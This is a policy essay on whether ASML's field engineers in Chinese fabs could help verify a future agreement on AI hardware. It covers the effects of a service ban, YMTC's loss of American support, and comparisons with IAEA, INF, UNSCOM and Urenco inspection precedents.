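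Remote connections would be unlikely to last, even if the law allowed them, because an owner who no longer got a diagnosis in return would have little reason to keep sending data abroad.

Engineers from other foreign companies would still be in China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together booked $19 billion of revenue there in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. But American rules already keep these companies out of the advanced fabs, where the MATCH Act would also restrict Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. In older fabs, the bill's countrywide controls cover immersion scanners but probably not simpler DUV machines. An ASML engineer repairing a simpler machine might still see that an immersion scanner was in its bay, but would not be allowed to service it.

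Outsiders can also buy finished chips and take them apart, as TechInsights does. This shows what a company can make, but not which building or scanner it used.

### YMTC after the American engineers left

YMTC is the best-documented case of a Chinese fab losing foreign service. In 2022 its 232-layer flash chip was on track to challenge Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The departure of KLA and Lam put its mass production in doubt, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC making progress*.

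South China Morning Post's *China’s top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties with domestic supplier* reports, based on two unnamed people, that YMTC worked with Chinese companies in 2023 on substitutes for parts in its Lam machines, including the electrostatic chucks that hold the wafer in place. One of the two said YMTC was also looking for foreign companies outside the United States to maintain its equipment, and warned that without local parts its yield, the share of chips that work, would gradually fall.

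YMTC had started replacing foreign tools well before the ban. After Wuhan's lockdown ended in April 2020, it stationed hundreds of engineers on its production site, many from little-known Chinese equipment suppliers. They worked three shifts a day to replace as many of these tools as possible, according to KrASIA's *US-China tech war*. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) reports that by September 2024 Chinese suppliers such as AMEC, Naura and Piotech were handling major production processes, although YMTC still relied on key machines from ASML and Lam.

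Accounts of the results differ. In 2025 Choi Jeong-dong, a vice president of TechInsights, said YMTC had stopped gaining market share because US sanctions kept it from expanding its fabs. YMTC's share had passed 5 percent by 2023 but fell below that again in the second quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*, which reports Choi's remarks, adds that YMTC's machines were showing signs of age and that the company would have to use research engineers to adjust production tools.

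Less than a year later, in the first quarter of 2026, YMTC earned a net profit of 33.4 billion yuan on revenue of 47.0 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026). That was more profit than in all its previous years combined. The figures show that YMTC was still selling a great many chips more than three years after the American engineers left. They don't show that the machines were in good condition, because the 71 percent margin suggests that much of the profit came from high memory prices.

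It is hard to draw conclusions about scanners from this. The same rules stopped YMTC from buying new American machines, so the slowdown can't be attributed to lost service alone. The rules also allowed ASML's non-American engineers to continue servicing machines, so YMTC may have had their help throughout, although Tom's Hardware says foreign vendors stopped servicing completely. YMTC was also replacing machines that etch wafers or add material to them, which Chinese companies can make, but TechPowerUp reported in 2023 that lithography still had no viable Chinese alternative.

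YMTC also became harder to observe from outside. It reportedly asked suppliers to remove logos and other marks from their equipment to avoid further US sanctions, according to TechPowerUp. Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools* notes that neither Chinese toolmakers nor their customers want outsiders to see their progress. Most of what the public knows about YMTC since 2022 comes from unnamed insiders, chips that TechInsights has examined and the company's financial results. These sources would be of little help to an inspector looking for a particular machine.

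### Who would look after the scanners

ASML's local engineers and the customer technicians it has trained are the obvious candidates to maintain the scanners. Both groups know the procedures, but they would no longer have specialists abroad to help with difficult faults.

Independent engineers already work on ASML's machines in China, and they fitted the parts in the upgraded scanners that the Financial Times described in December 2025. According to Fudzilla, ASML is not allowed to improve a scanner's overlay or raise its throughput by more than 1 percent, so the independents did work that ASML's own engineers had to refuse. Anyone who can fit and calibrate a wafer stage can probably also do much of the routine maintenance.

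Parts may be scarcer than skills. Dealers have a limited number of old machines to break up, and Tom's Hardware places some of the other suppliers in "regulatory grey zones". Chinese owners could also strip scanners they have bought but not yet installed, which would be expensive but could keep others running. IO+ reports that YMTC and the memory maker CXMT have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion.

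Lasers are likely to be the hardest parts to replace. Cymer and Gigaphoton dominate the market, and Beijing RSLaser, the Chinese company trying to compete with them, has supplied light sources for older machines, according to The Next Web. The hard part is building a laser that stays stable at high power.

There is little public evidence on replacement service, and most of it comes from unnamed people. It doesn't show how many scanners independent engineers maintain or how well those machines run a year later. No public account describes a fab that kept immersion scanners in production for years after losing all support from their maker.

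Forecasts of how soon the scanners would deteriorate are no firmer. IO+ expects yields to fall within 12 to 18 months but gives no source. *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that chipmaking tools degrade rapidly once upkeep stops. *Lithography*, by an anonymous industry veteran, however, says immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance. These views are compatible if the machines run well for a few months and then get steadily worse.

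### Whether a ban would help China

@lithos_graphein argues in the November 2026 article that a ban would give China the technology it is meant to withhold. The article values the 350 immersion scanners at more than $25 billion, or about $71 million each. Once ASML had left, the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna could service the machines and copy them part by part. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) describes Aishengna as a little-known state-backed company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital. It is reportedly coordinating limited production of Chinese-designed scanners.

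@lithos_graphein worries less about the parts than about the data the scanners generate as they run. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and the fabs can't see it. A Chinese toolmaker with this data could learn to build the scanners that China can't import, and export controls would then no longer matter.

But ASML's departure wouldn't by itself reveal data that is hidden from the fabs today. Aishengna would have to get past whatever protects the data and then learn to interpret it, probably with help from former ASML engineers. Chinese owners can already take a scanner apart if they are willing to risk losing it. A ban would mainly remove a deterrent, since an owner caught copying one scanner today could lose ASML's help with all the others.

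The article also argues that Washington can wait. It claims that Nikon can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs even though they are as good as ASML's, and that a Chinese newcomer would have even less chance while fabs can keep using ASML's machines. It adds that the chips fabs can make with those machines will eventually become obsolete. @lithos_graphein promises a later article on other ways to limit China's advanced production.

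Nobody seems to have replied to the article directly, but other forecasts conflict with it. Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to mass-produce immersion scanners within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Zhang that China's lithography industry would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. If these forecasts are right, foreign service will matter less each year, which is a reason to use the threat of withdrawal sooner rather than later.

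The first Chinese machines will be few and probably not very good. China plans 20 immersion scanners for 2027, about 15 percent of the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025, according to Euronext's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught US China squeeze* (2026). The Takshashila Institution regards the current Chinese machines as prototypes, well behind ASML's in speed, yield and overlay.

Supporters of a ban care mostly about what the existing scanners produce. Wccftech's *China’s Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML* explains that SMIC makes its 7 nm-class chips on ASML's DUV machines. Repairing those machines can therefore help keep restricted production going. The article also quotes Senator Jim Risch, who backs the MATCH Act, on the need to close "servicing" loopholes. Stockpiling strengthens the case for a ban, because if chipmakers already own enough scanners for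 three years of growth, banning sales alone would have little effect in that time.

They can also argue that the engineers' knowledge is worth little to governments. An engineer can't normally tell an AI chip from a phone chip, reports stay with the vendor, and local staff have to obey Chinese law. Engineers also don't see some of the most sensitive work. *Peking erzielt Durchbruch im Feldzug gegen Europas Chip-Vormacht* (Beijing achieves a breakthrough in its campaign against Europe's chip dominance; Vogel, 2026) describes a Chinese effort to copy ASML's technology using cover names and high-security laboratories.

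3DTested summarises an account of an ASML offer, but ASML denies the account. If it is true, at least one American official may have valued the engineers' knowledge more highly.

Keeping engineers in place also gives a government leverage, because it can threaten to withdraw service only while service continues. A fab that has learned to manage without that service is less vulnerable to the threat. YMTC's history only partly supports this, because the company was replacing foreign tools two years before the Americans left. Chinese fabs as a whole now buy about 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs*. They made that shift while ASML was still servicing their scanners. Leverage probably lasts longest in lithography, which *Can China build its own ASML?* (Cheng,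 Li and Tabeta, 2025) calls an uphill battle for Beijing.

### When lost information would outweigh lost production

The effect of a ban depends on what would happen without the vendor as well as on what the vendor does now:

information lost = what officials learn with engineers there − what they would learn anyway

production lost = output with vendor service − output with replacement service

Nobody has published reliable figures for either loss. They also have no common unit, so a government has to decide how much production it would trade for a better view of the scanners. A ban is more likely to do more harm than good if the following conditions hold.

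| Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Engineers' observations reach officials who can act on them | No public evidence that they do |
| Officials couldn't get the same information elsewhere | Likely for serial numbers and locations; less so for the kinds of chip a company can make |
| Replacement engineers and parts keep most scanners running | Uncertain; YMTC kept producing, but may still have had ASML's help |
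| A ban speeds up production of Chinese scanners, which no foreign vendor can track | ASML and @lithos_graphein think it would; the size of the effect is unknown |

A ban in 2026 would probably destroy little information that governments use, because no known channel brings them what the engineers learn. This strengthens the case for a ban meant to reduce chip production over the next few years. The case is weaker if governments expect to agree limits on AI hardware while these scanners still work, because inspectors would then have to find several hundred machines using records that ended when the engineers left.

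Even if a ban stopped many of the scanners from working, there would still be parts to track. The owner of a broken scanner could use its parts to repair others, and would have no reason to tell ASML where the parts went.

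## How field service differs from formal inspection

A fab's owner lets a vendor engineer in to repair a machine, while a formal inspector enters because the owner's government has agreed to let outsiders check what that government has declared. Both might read the same serial number on the same scanner, but the owner can turn the engineer away without breaking any international agreement.

No treaty covers chip fabs yet, so examples of formal inspection have to come from weapons agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. The terms come from a model safeguards agreement it drew up in the early 1970s.

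The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went further and let inspectors live next to a factory. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and let each side keep up to 30 monitors at one of the other's missile plants. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) reports that from June 1988, 30 Soviet monitors lived in Utah and checked vehicles leaving the Hercules factory at Magna, which made the Pershing II missile. The Americans chose the plant that made SS-20 missiles in Votkinsk, a town near the Urals that was then closed to foreigners.

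| | Field service visit | IAEA inspection | INF resident monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the visit | The customer, by contract or by calling for help | The IAEA, up to agreed limits | Nobody; the monitors are always there |
| Right of entry | None without the customer's permission | Access to agreed points in each plant | A post at the gate, but no access to the plant |
| Choice of what to examine | The machine that needs work | Records, nuclear material and instruments at the agreed points | Any departing vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile |
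| Notice | Agreed with the customer | 24 hours or a week; sometimes none | None |
| Independence | Works for a company that the customer pays | Works for an international agency; the state can reject individuals | Citizen of the rival state; the host can reject individuals |
| Records and seals | Writes a service report that belongs to the vendor | Examines records, takes measurements and applies seals where agreed | Uses scales, sensors and imaging equipment at the gate |
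| Right to question staff | None, but talks to them all the time | None in the model agreement | Can ask the official escort to clarify something |
| Legal protection | Ordinary local law | Immunity for official work | Immunity similar to a diplomat's |
| Duty to report | To the vendor, about the repair | The IAEA gives the state its results and conclusions | A written report every month |
| What follows a refusal | The vendor loses the job | The IAEA's board can report the state to the UN | The two governments take up the dispute |

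### What an inspector's rights add

A fab's owner can predict service visits because the owner arranges them. The IAEA normally gives a day's notice before inspecting plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice at most other plants. But it may also make some routine inspections unannounced, chosen at random, so an operator can't be sure that any given day is safe for cheating. Inspectors with the same right in fabs could go directly to a scanner that vendor engineers never visit, which is the one an owner would prefer to move.

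Refusing a formal inspection is also much more visible than refusing a service visit. If a fab cancels an engineer's appointment, governments may never hear about it. When North Korea wanted to restart its nuclear programme in December 2002, it had to cut the IAEA's seals, obstruct the agency's surveillance equipment and expel the last two inspectors, as the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* describes. Other governments knew within days, and the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council the following February. This clear warning didn't stop the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

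Koopmanschap and Barten describe a harsher response for AI chips, in which production stops at any fab that can't be tracked. They consider only whether this is technically feasible and leave aside law and sovereignty. Those issues would decide whether production stopped, because a state that had just expelled the inspectors would be unlikely to close its fabs when they asked.

Inspectors' duty of confidentiality also suits a treaty better than a vendor engineer's does. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any other state, with narrow exceptions for its own board and staff. A vendor's engineer owes confidentiality to the customer, so the promise that protects trade secrets also stops the engineer from disclosing evidence of a violation to outsiders.

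### Where inspectors have less access than engineers

Formal inspectors often have limited access to a plant. On a routine visit, IAEA inspectors can go only to points agreed in advance. The state can send officials to accompany them and can object to any inspector the agency proposes. Inspectors may not operate the plant's equipment or tell its staff to do so, and must ask the operator to run anything they want to see working. Under these rules, an inspector couldn't open a scanner, which a service engineer does as a normal part of the job.

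The INF monitors had even less access to the factory. Scher and colleagues, who use the treaty as a precedent for their draft agreement on AI, note that the monitors couldn't enter the site. They could weigh and measure vehicles leaving it. If a vehicle carried a permitted missile as big as a banned one, they could measure the missile's container and image the contents. They could have a container opened only eight times a year.

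Monitoring the gates might suit fabs well. A scanner is large and heavy, so monitors could notice one arriving or leaving without seeing the clean room, and the owner's trade secrets would be safer than with an engineer at the machine. The monitors would need to know the smallest module worth stopping, because an owner could take a scanner apart and send it out in several vans. They also couldn't tell what the scanners inside were printing.

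Gate monitors can't detect anything at a factory they aren't watching. Resident monitoring under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a new banned missile and gave notice in February 2019 that it was withdrawing from the treaty, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Russia built that missile at a different company from the one at Votkinsk, so monitors there would probably have missed it even if they had stayed.

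The IAEA had a similar problem because its standard inspections concentrate on material that states have declared. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA says is mainly meant to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well. States that accept it must declare more and give inspectors broader access. An agreement on AI hardware would need similar provisions from the start if inspectors were to look for scanners outside declared fabs.

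Broader access could put engineers at risk if their observations led inspectors to a site. When the IAEA seeks such access in the United States, the U.S. Code requires the government to tell the owner the purpose of the visit and the basis for selecting the site. If that basis was a remark in a service report, an accurate notice would identify the vendor and perhaps the engineer. Inspectors who used such tips would need another reason to visit that they could state openly, such as a mismatch in the declared serial numbers.

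Inspectors' power to question staff varies by treaty. The IAEA's model agreement lists what inspectors may examine and doesn't mention interviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors an explicit right to interview a plant's staff, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. An agreement on AI hardware could copy that right and extend it to vendor engineers, who might be the easiest people in a fab to interview because they regularly leave it. But staff who know an interview is official will choose their words carefully, so a service engineer who asks a technician why the overlay has to be so tight is more likely to get a candid answer.

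### What the engineer has that an inspector lacks

A vendor's service engineer knows how a scanner behaves when it is working normally and can recognise a part that doesn't belong. An inspectorate could hire former vendor engineers for this skill, and probably should, but their knowledge would go out of date as the machines changed. The vendor also has the drawings, the diagnostic software and the machine's history.

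The difference in time on site is enormous. Under the IAEA's model agreement, routine inspection of a reactor can take up to one-sixth of a "man-year" annually. The agreement counts a man-year as 300 days of up to eight hours, so the limit is 50 days. ASML's published staff numbers imply about 31 engineer-hours a week for the average machine. In a fab with 20 ASML scanners, that comes to:

31 × 20 × 52 / 8 ≈ 4,030 eight-hour days a year

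This is about 80 times the inspection limit for a reactor. The limits are higher for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, but even there the limit can be as low as 450 days. The engineers spend nearly all their time on repairs, and one day of deliberate searching may be worth many days of changing filters. But they can often notice that a scanner is gone just by being in the room.

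Service engineers also have the advantage of being wanted by the customer. A stopped scanner costs a fab thousands of euros a minute, so the fab has a strong incentive to get an engineer to the machine quickly and answer questions about the fault. Even under a treaty, operators would only tolerate inspectors, who interrupt production and offer nothing in return.

### How spying damaged trust in UNSCOM

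Iraq's experience with UN inspectors shows what can happen when people in a country for one purpose also work for another. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its staff, equipment and intelligence. Iraq complained repeatedly that the inspectors were spying for the United States.

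Some of the complaints turned out to be justified. The US government confirmed reports that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from the Iraqi security services, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that, in a separate operation, American technicians who installed and ran monitoring equipment for UNSCOM had hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM hadn't known, and the information had nothing to do with its task of finding banned weapons. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly.

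A government spokesman quoted by CBS News denied that the United States had used intelligence gathered in support of UNSCOM to try to bring down the Iraqi government, and cast doubt on the claims of former employees. One former inspector, Scott Ritter, had written in a forthcoming book that he knew of CIA operatives on the inspection teams.

Arms Control Today judged that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the reports didn't end the inspections. But they made it harder to argue that Iraq should let the same organisation back in. At the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Iraq didn't admit them until November 2002.

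The technicians who reportedly hid the antennas had a practical reason to be at the equipment and the skill to alter it, as vendor engineers do. If a government secretly used a vendor's engineers, customers would have reason to suspect every engineer from that vendor and perhaps from others. The disputed story that ASML offered to have its engineers report to Washington is therefore damaging even if it is false.

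Inspectors can still accept intelligence despite UNSCOM's history. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They also warn that authorising an international agency to spy would create new risks for the states it inspects. A workable rule would let governments give information to inspectors but stop inspectors from passing their findings back to any one government. The same rule could apply to vendors, whose records would go only to the treaty body.

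### Whether a duty to report would end the welcome

If service engineers had to report what they saw, owners would react differently depending on what they had to hide. An owner who has declared a scanner truthfully loses little if the engineer reports its serial number and location, since the treaty body already has both, and would still call the vendor when the machine broke down. An owner who has moved a scanner, or fitted parts the agreement forbids, would stop calling if there was any other way to keep the machines running.

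Most owners probably fall between these cases. They comply with the agreement but have commercial secrets, such as a new process or a customer's name. A duty to report "anything suspicious" would worry them, because they couldn't predict what an engineer might find suspicious. They could respond by covering screens and escorting engineers everywhere. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting official interviews to a narrow range of agreed questions, and limiting engineers' reports in the same way would help. But a narrow duty would leave out the unexpected observations that only an engineer can make.

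There is a little evidence that suspicion alone doesn't stop fabs from admitting a vendor's engineers. The allegation about ASML's offer to Washington became public in November 2025. Five months later, ASML was planning to hire about 300 more people in China, including service engineers, so it evidently still expected Chinese fabs to let them in. But its customers may have believed the denial, or had no one else to service their scanners. If independent repairers improved or Chinese scanners became good enough, customers would have more choice, so a reporting duty they would accept in 2026 might drive them away by 2030.

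The duty to report would also have to cover every company that services scanners. If ASML's engineers had to report and Nikon's didn't, some customers would switch to Nikon. If both had to report but independent repairers didn't, the owners with the most to hide would go to the independents. Only the government of the country where the fab is located could impose the duty on all of these companies.

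### Giving service records to inspectors

The simplest way to combine field service with formal inspection would be for vendors to give inspectors their service records. Inspectors who visit a fab twice a year would then have some evidence, from a company that doesn't own the fab, of what happened between visits. They could look for scanners that had changed bays, dropped out of the records or received an unusual number of parts.

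The IAEA makes full use of the accounts that each state keeps of its own nuclear material, but also takes independent measurements to check them. When material moves between plants, the IAEA compares the amount the sender recorded with the amount the receiver recorded. A treaty body could compare the vendor's list of scanners with the owner's declaration in the same way and investigate every difference. Scher and Thiergart want fab inspections to include inventory audits, and the auditors could check the inventory against the vendor's list.

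Sharing service records with inspectors would require the consent of the vendor, its government, and any customers whose contracts keep the records confidential. In China the government would also have to approve, because its data law restricts what companies can hand to foreign authorities. Under the IAEA's model agreement, if a state considers design information especially sensitive, the agency will examine it on the state's own premises. Inspectors could similarly read detailed service reports at the fab and take away only serial numbers and dates, which would avoid some of these obstacles.

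The owner could more easily alter a copy kept at the fab. The inspectors could ask the vendor's headquarters how many visits it had recorded for each machine, which would reveal a missing report but not a rewritten one. Engineers and local managers may also write less in the reports once they know that inspectors will read them, and the records would gradually lose the details that made them useful.

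### Inspectors who join service visits

An inspector who accompanied an engineer would see the scanner with its covers off. Since an inspector may not operate the equipment, the engineer could read out the exposure counter or show the inspector the serial number on the wafer stage. The INF Treaty had a similar arrangement for photographs. At many inspections only the host's escorts could use the camera, so inspectors told them what to photograph, and each side kept a copy.

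These visits would need the consent of the fab's owner, its government, and the vendor, whose technology the inspector would also see. The vendor might object most strongly, because it keeps the inside of its scanners secret from competitors and would not want an inspector from a country with its own scanner industry to see it. The treaty body could let vendors reject individual inspectors, as states can under the IAEA's agreement, provided that repeated refusals had consequences.

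It would be impractical for inspectors to join service engineers on breakdown visits, because a stopped scanner costs its owner €2,000 a minute, or €120,000 for a one-hour wait for an inspector. Joining scheduled maintenance would cost much less, but the owner helps to choose those dates and could prepare for them. The treaty body could make preparation harder by deciding at short notice which scheduled visits to join.

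If a vendor engineer accompanied an inspector, fab staff might be more guarded the next time the engineer came alone. The inspector would also often depend on the engineer to explain what they were both looking at, so their accounts would not be fully independent. An inspectorate that employed former scanner engineers could check the explanation, but it would then have less need of the vendor's engineers.

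### A signed confirmation at every visit

An agreement could require the engineer to record the scanner's serial number, its bay and the date on a short form at each visit. The engineer and a representative of the fab would sign the form, and each would keep a copy and send one to the treaty body. Similarly, under the INF Treaty, a member of each side signed for every measurement, and the host could add written comments to the inspectors' report.

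The second signature commits the owner, who couldn't blame an error in the vendor's files if the scanner later turned out to have been elsewhere. The owner, the vendor and the fab's government would all have to agree to the form, but they should find it easier to accept than opening the full service records.

Inspectors could check a sample of the forms by going to see the machines. Suppose 350 immersion scanners each get a form every month, which makes 4,200 a year. One scanner has been removed, and somebody signs a false form for it every month. If inspectors follow up 5 percent of forms at random, or about four a week, and always notice a missing scanner, their chance of catching the fraud within a year is:

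1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent

Following up 10 percent of the forms would raise this to about 72 percent. The inspectors would have to arrive within days of choosing a form, because a longer delay might give the owner time to bring the scanner back or find an excuse for its absence.

The forms could fail if engineers copied the number from the work order instead of reading it from the machine. An owner could also pressure a local engineer to sign, and the engineer would have little protection. No form would exist for a scanner that nobody services. The treaty body could require a confirmation visit for every declared scanner, including idle ones, but someone would have to pay for visits that repair nothing. The form also wouldn't help establish what the scanner had printed.

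### Service only for declared machines

Vendors could refuse to service undeclared scanners. Anyone hiding a scanner would then have to maintain it without the vendor's engineers, parts or software, which would give owners a reason to declare. A reporting duty alone would instead give dishonest owners a reason to avoid the vendor.

Nuclear exporters apply a similar rule. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016), which 48 governments had adopted, suppliers should send listed nuclear equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can inspect all of that state's peaceful nuclear activities. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the state rejects other checks, the state should return the equipment if the supplier asks. An AI agreement could give scanner suppliers the same right, though nobody should expect an owner who has expelled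 the inspectors to return a scanner.

Supplier governments could impose this condition without the fab owner's agreement, which none of the other arrangements allows. The Netherlands and Japan would have to act together, and the United States could apply the same rule to lasers and other American parts. China might accept the condition as part of an agreement it had joined, but would probably treat it as another export control if these governments imposed it.

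An owner could get around the rule by moving parts from a declared scanner to a hidden one. The vendor could make this harder by supplying a new part only when it got the old one back. Stopping owners from using independent repairers and parts from dismantled machines, as some Chinese fabs already do, would be more difficult. The rule would therefore be strongest for EUV scanners, which need the most help from ASML, and weakest for old DUV machines. It would have no effect on a fab that had already lost the vendor's service to an export ban.

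Exceptions could also weaken an agreement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines allow exports to a state without full safeguards if they are essential for the safe operation of an existing plant. Russia used this exception to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors in 2001, and most other members of the group objected. A broken scanner can also be dangerous, because it contains powerful lasers and heavy moving parts, so an agreement would need an exception for making it safe. Allowing engineers to shut a scanner down safely but not restart it could avoid a similar dispute.

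### Centrifuges that their operators may not open

Uranium enrichment offers the closest precedent for a supplier that keeps control of a machine inside a customer's plant. A gas centrifuge can make fuel for power stations or, with more enrichment, material for a bomb. Urenco, founded by Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, developed one of the most successful designs. A separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), now makes the centrifuges and holds the designs. Urenco and the French company Orano (formerly Areva) own ETC equally, and both use its centrifuges.

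*Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes plants with these centrifuges as "black boxes" to the companies that run them. The operator feeds uranium in and takes enriched uranium out, but doesn't get access to the technology inside. Some areas are "gray" because ETC has to share limited information with safety regulators and with people who build the centrifuges. The nuclear suppliers' guidelines recommend similar terms for enrichment plants based on established technology, so that the customer gets a working plant but can't copy it.

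The British, Dutch, German and French governments supervise the arrangement under the Treaty of Cardiff, whose text is in the UK Government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). A committee of the four governments must agree unanimously before the technology leaves their territory. Owning shares in ETC does not by itself entitle a shareholder to see classified information. France also promised to keep any plant that uses the centrifuges under IAEA safeguards, which it didn't otherwise have to do as a state with nuclear weapons.

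A later treaty, the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), set terms for new plants in the United States. It limits the technology to peaceful, non-explosive uses and restricts where it can go next. Technology from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands may return to any of those three countries, but technology from France may return only to France. The United States agreed to list the plants among the sites the IAEA may choose to inspect. This is a weaker promise than France's, since the IAEA can leave a listed plant uninspected.

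In these arrangements the supplier protects the technology, and the IAEA checks how the plant uses it. The four governments didn't treat ETC's knowledge of the plants as a substitute for inspection. The black box didn't keep inspectors out either. Since the 1980s the IAEA has been able to send inspectors into the centrifuge halls of commercial plants at short notice a limited number of times a year, on terms that protect the design.

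Under an agreement on AI hardware, the vendor could seal scanner modules such as the wafer stage, and only its engineers would be allowed to open them. A broken seal would show that somebody else had opened the module, which would help to detect the kind of unofficial upgrade that Chinese fabs have reportedly made. The inspectorate could add its own seal, so that neither the vendor nor the owner could open the module alone without leaving a trace.

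If only the vendor could open a scanner's sealed modules, customers would lose some control over machines they had bought. This would be harder for a fab to accept than for an enrichment plant, because a centrifuge can spin for many years without anyone opening it, while a scanner needs frequent work, some of which the customer's own technicians do now. Stoppages would last longer whenever the vendor's engineers were busy. Owners would be more likely to accept seals on new machines, as a condition of sale, than on the hundreds of scanners they already own.

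Black-boxing has failed to protect designs before. Hibbs and Rengifo recount how, in the 1970s, A. Q. Khan stole Dutch centrifuge designs that later helped secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor, so the leak came from the supplier's side. Seals on a scanner would not stop a vendor's employee from taking the designs, and ASML has already had several thefts.

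Control of the technology also does not guarantee control over its use. In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence purposes. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) predicts that Britain will build a separate plant, using ETC's centrifuges to make weapon-grade uranium for its submarines. The treaties ban the joint companies from making such uranium for weapons, but not for submarine fuel, and they give the partner governments no direct power to stop a dedicated British military plant. The partners could still use their votes in ETC to block the supply of centrifuges. The Dutch government seems unlikely to try, since it has told parliament that Urenco "is obliged to cooperate" with the request.

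The centrifuge treaties restrict countries without nuclear weapons more tightly than they restrict Britain, which helped to write them. An agreement on scanners could have the same imbalance if the governments that supply the machines also wrote the rules, and China would have good reason to check the draft for it.
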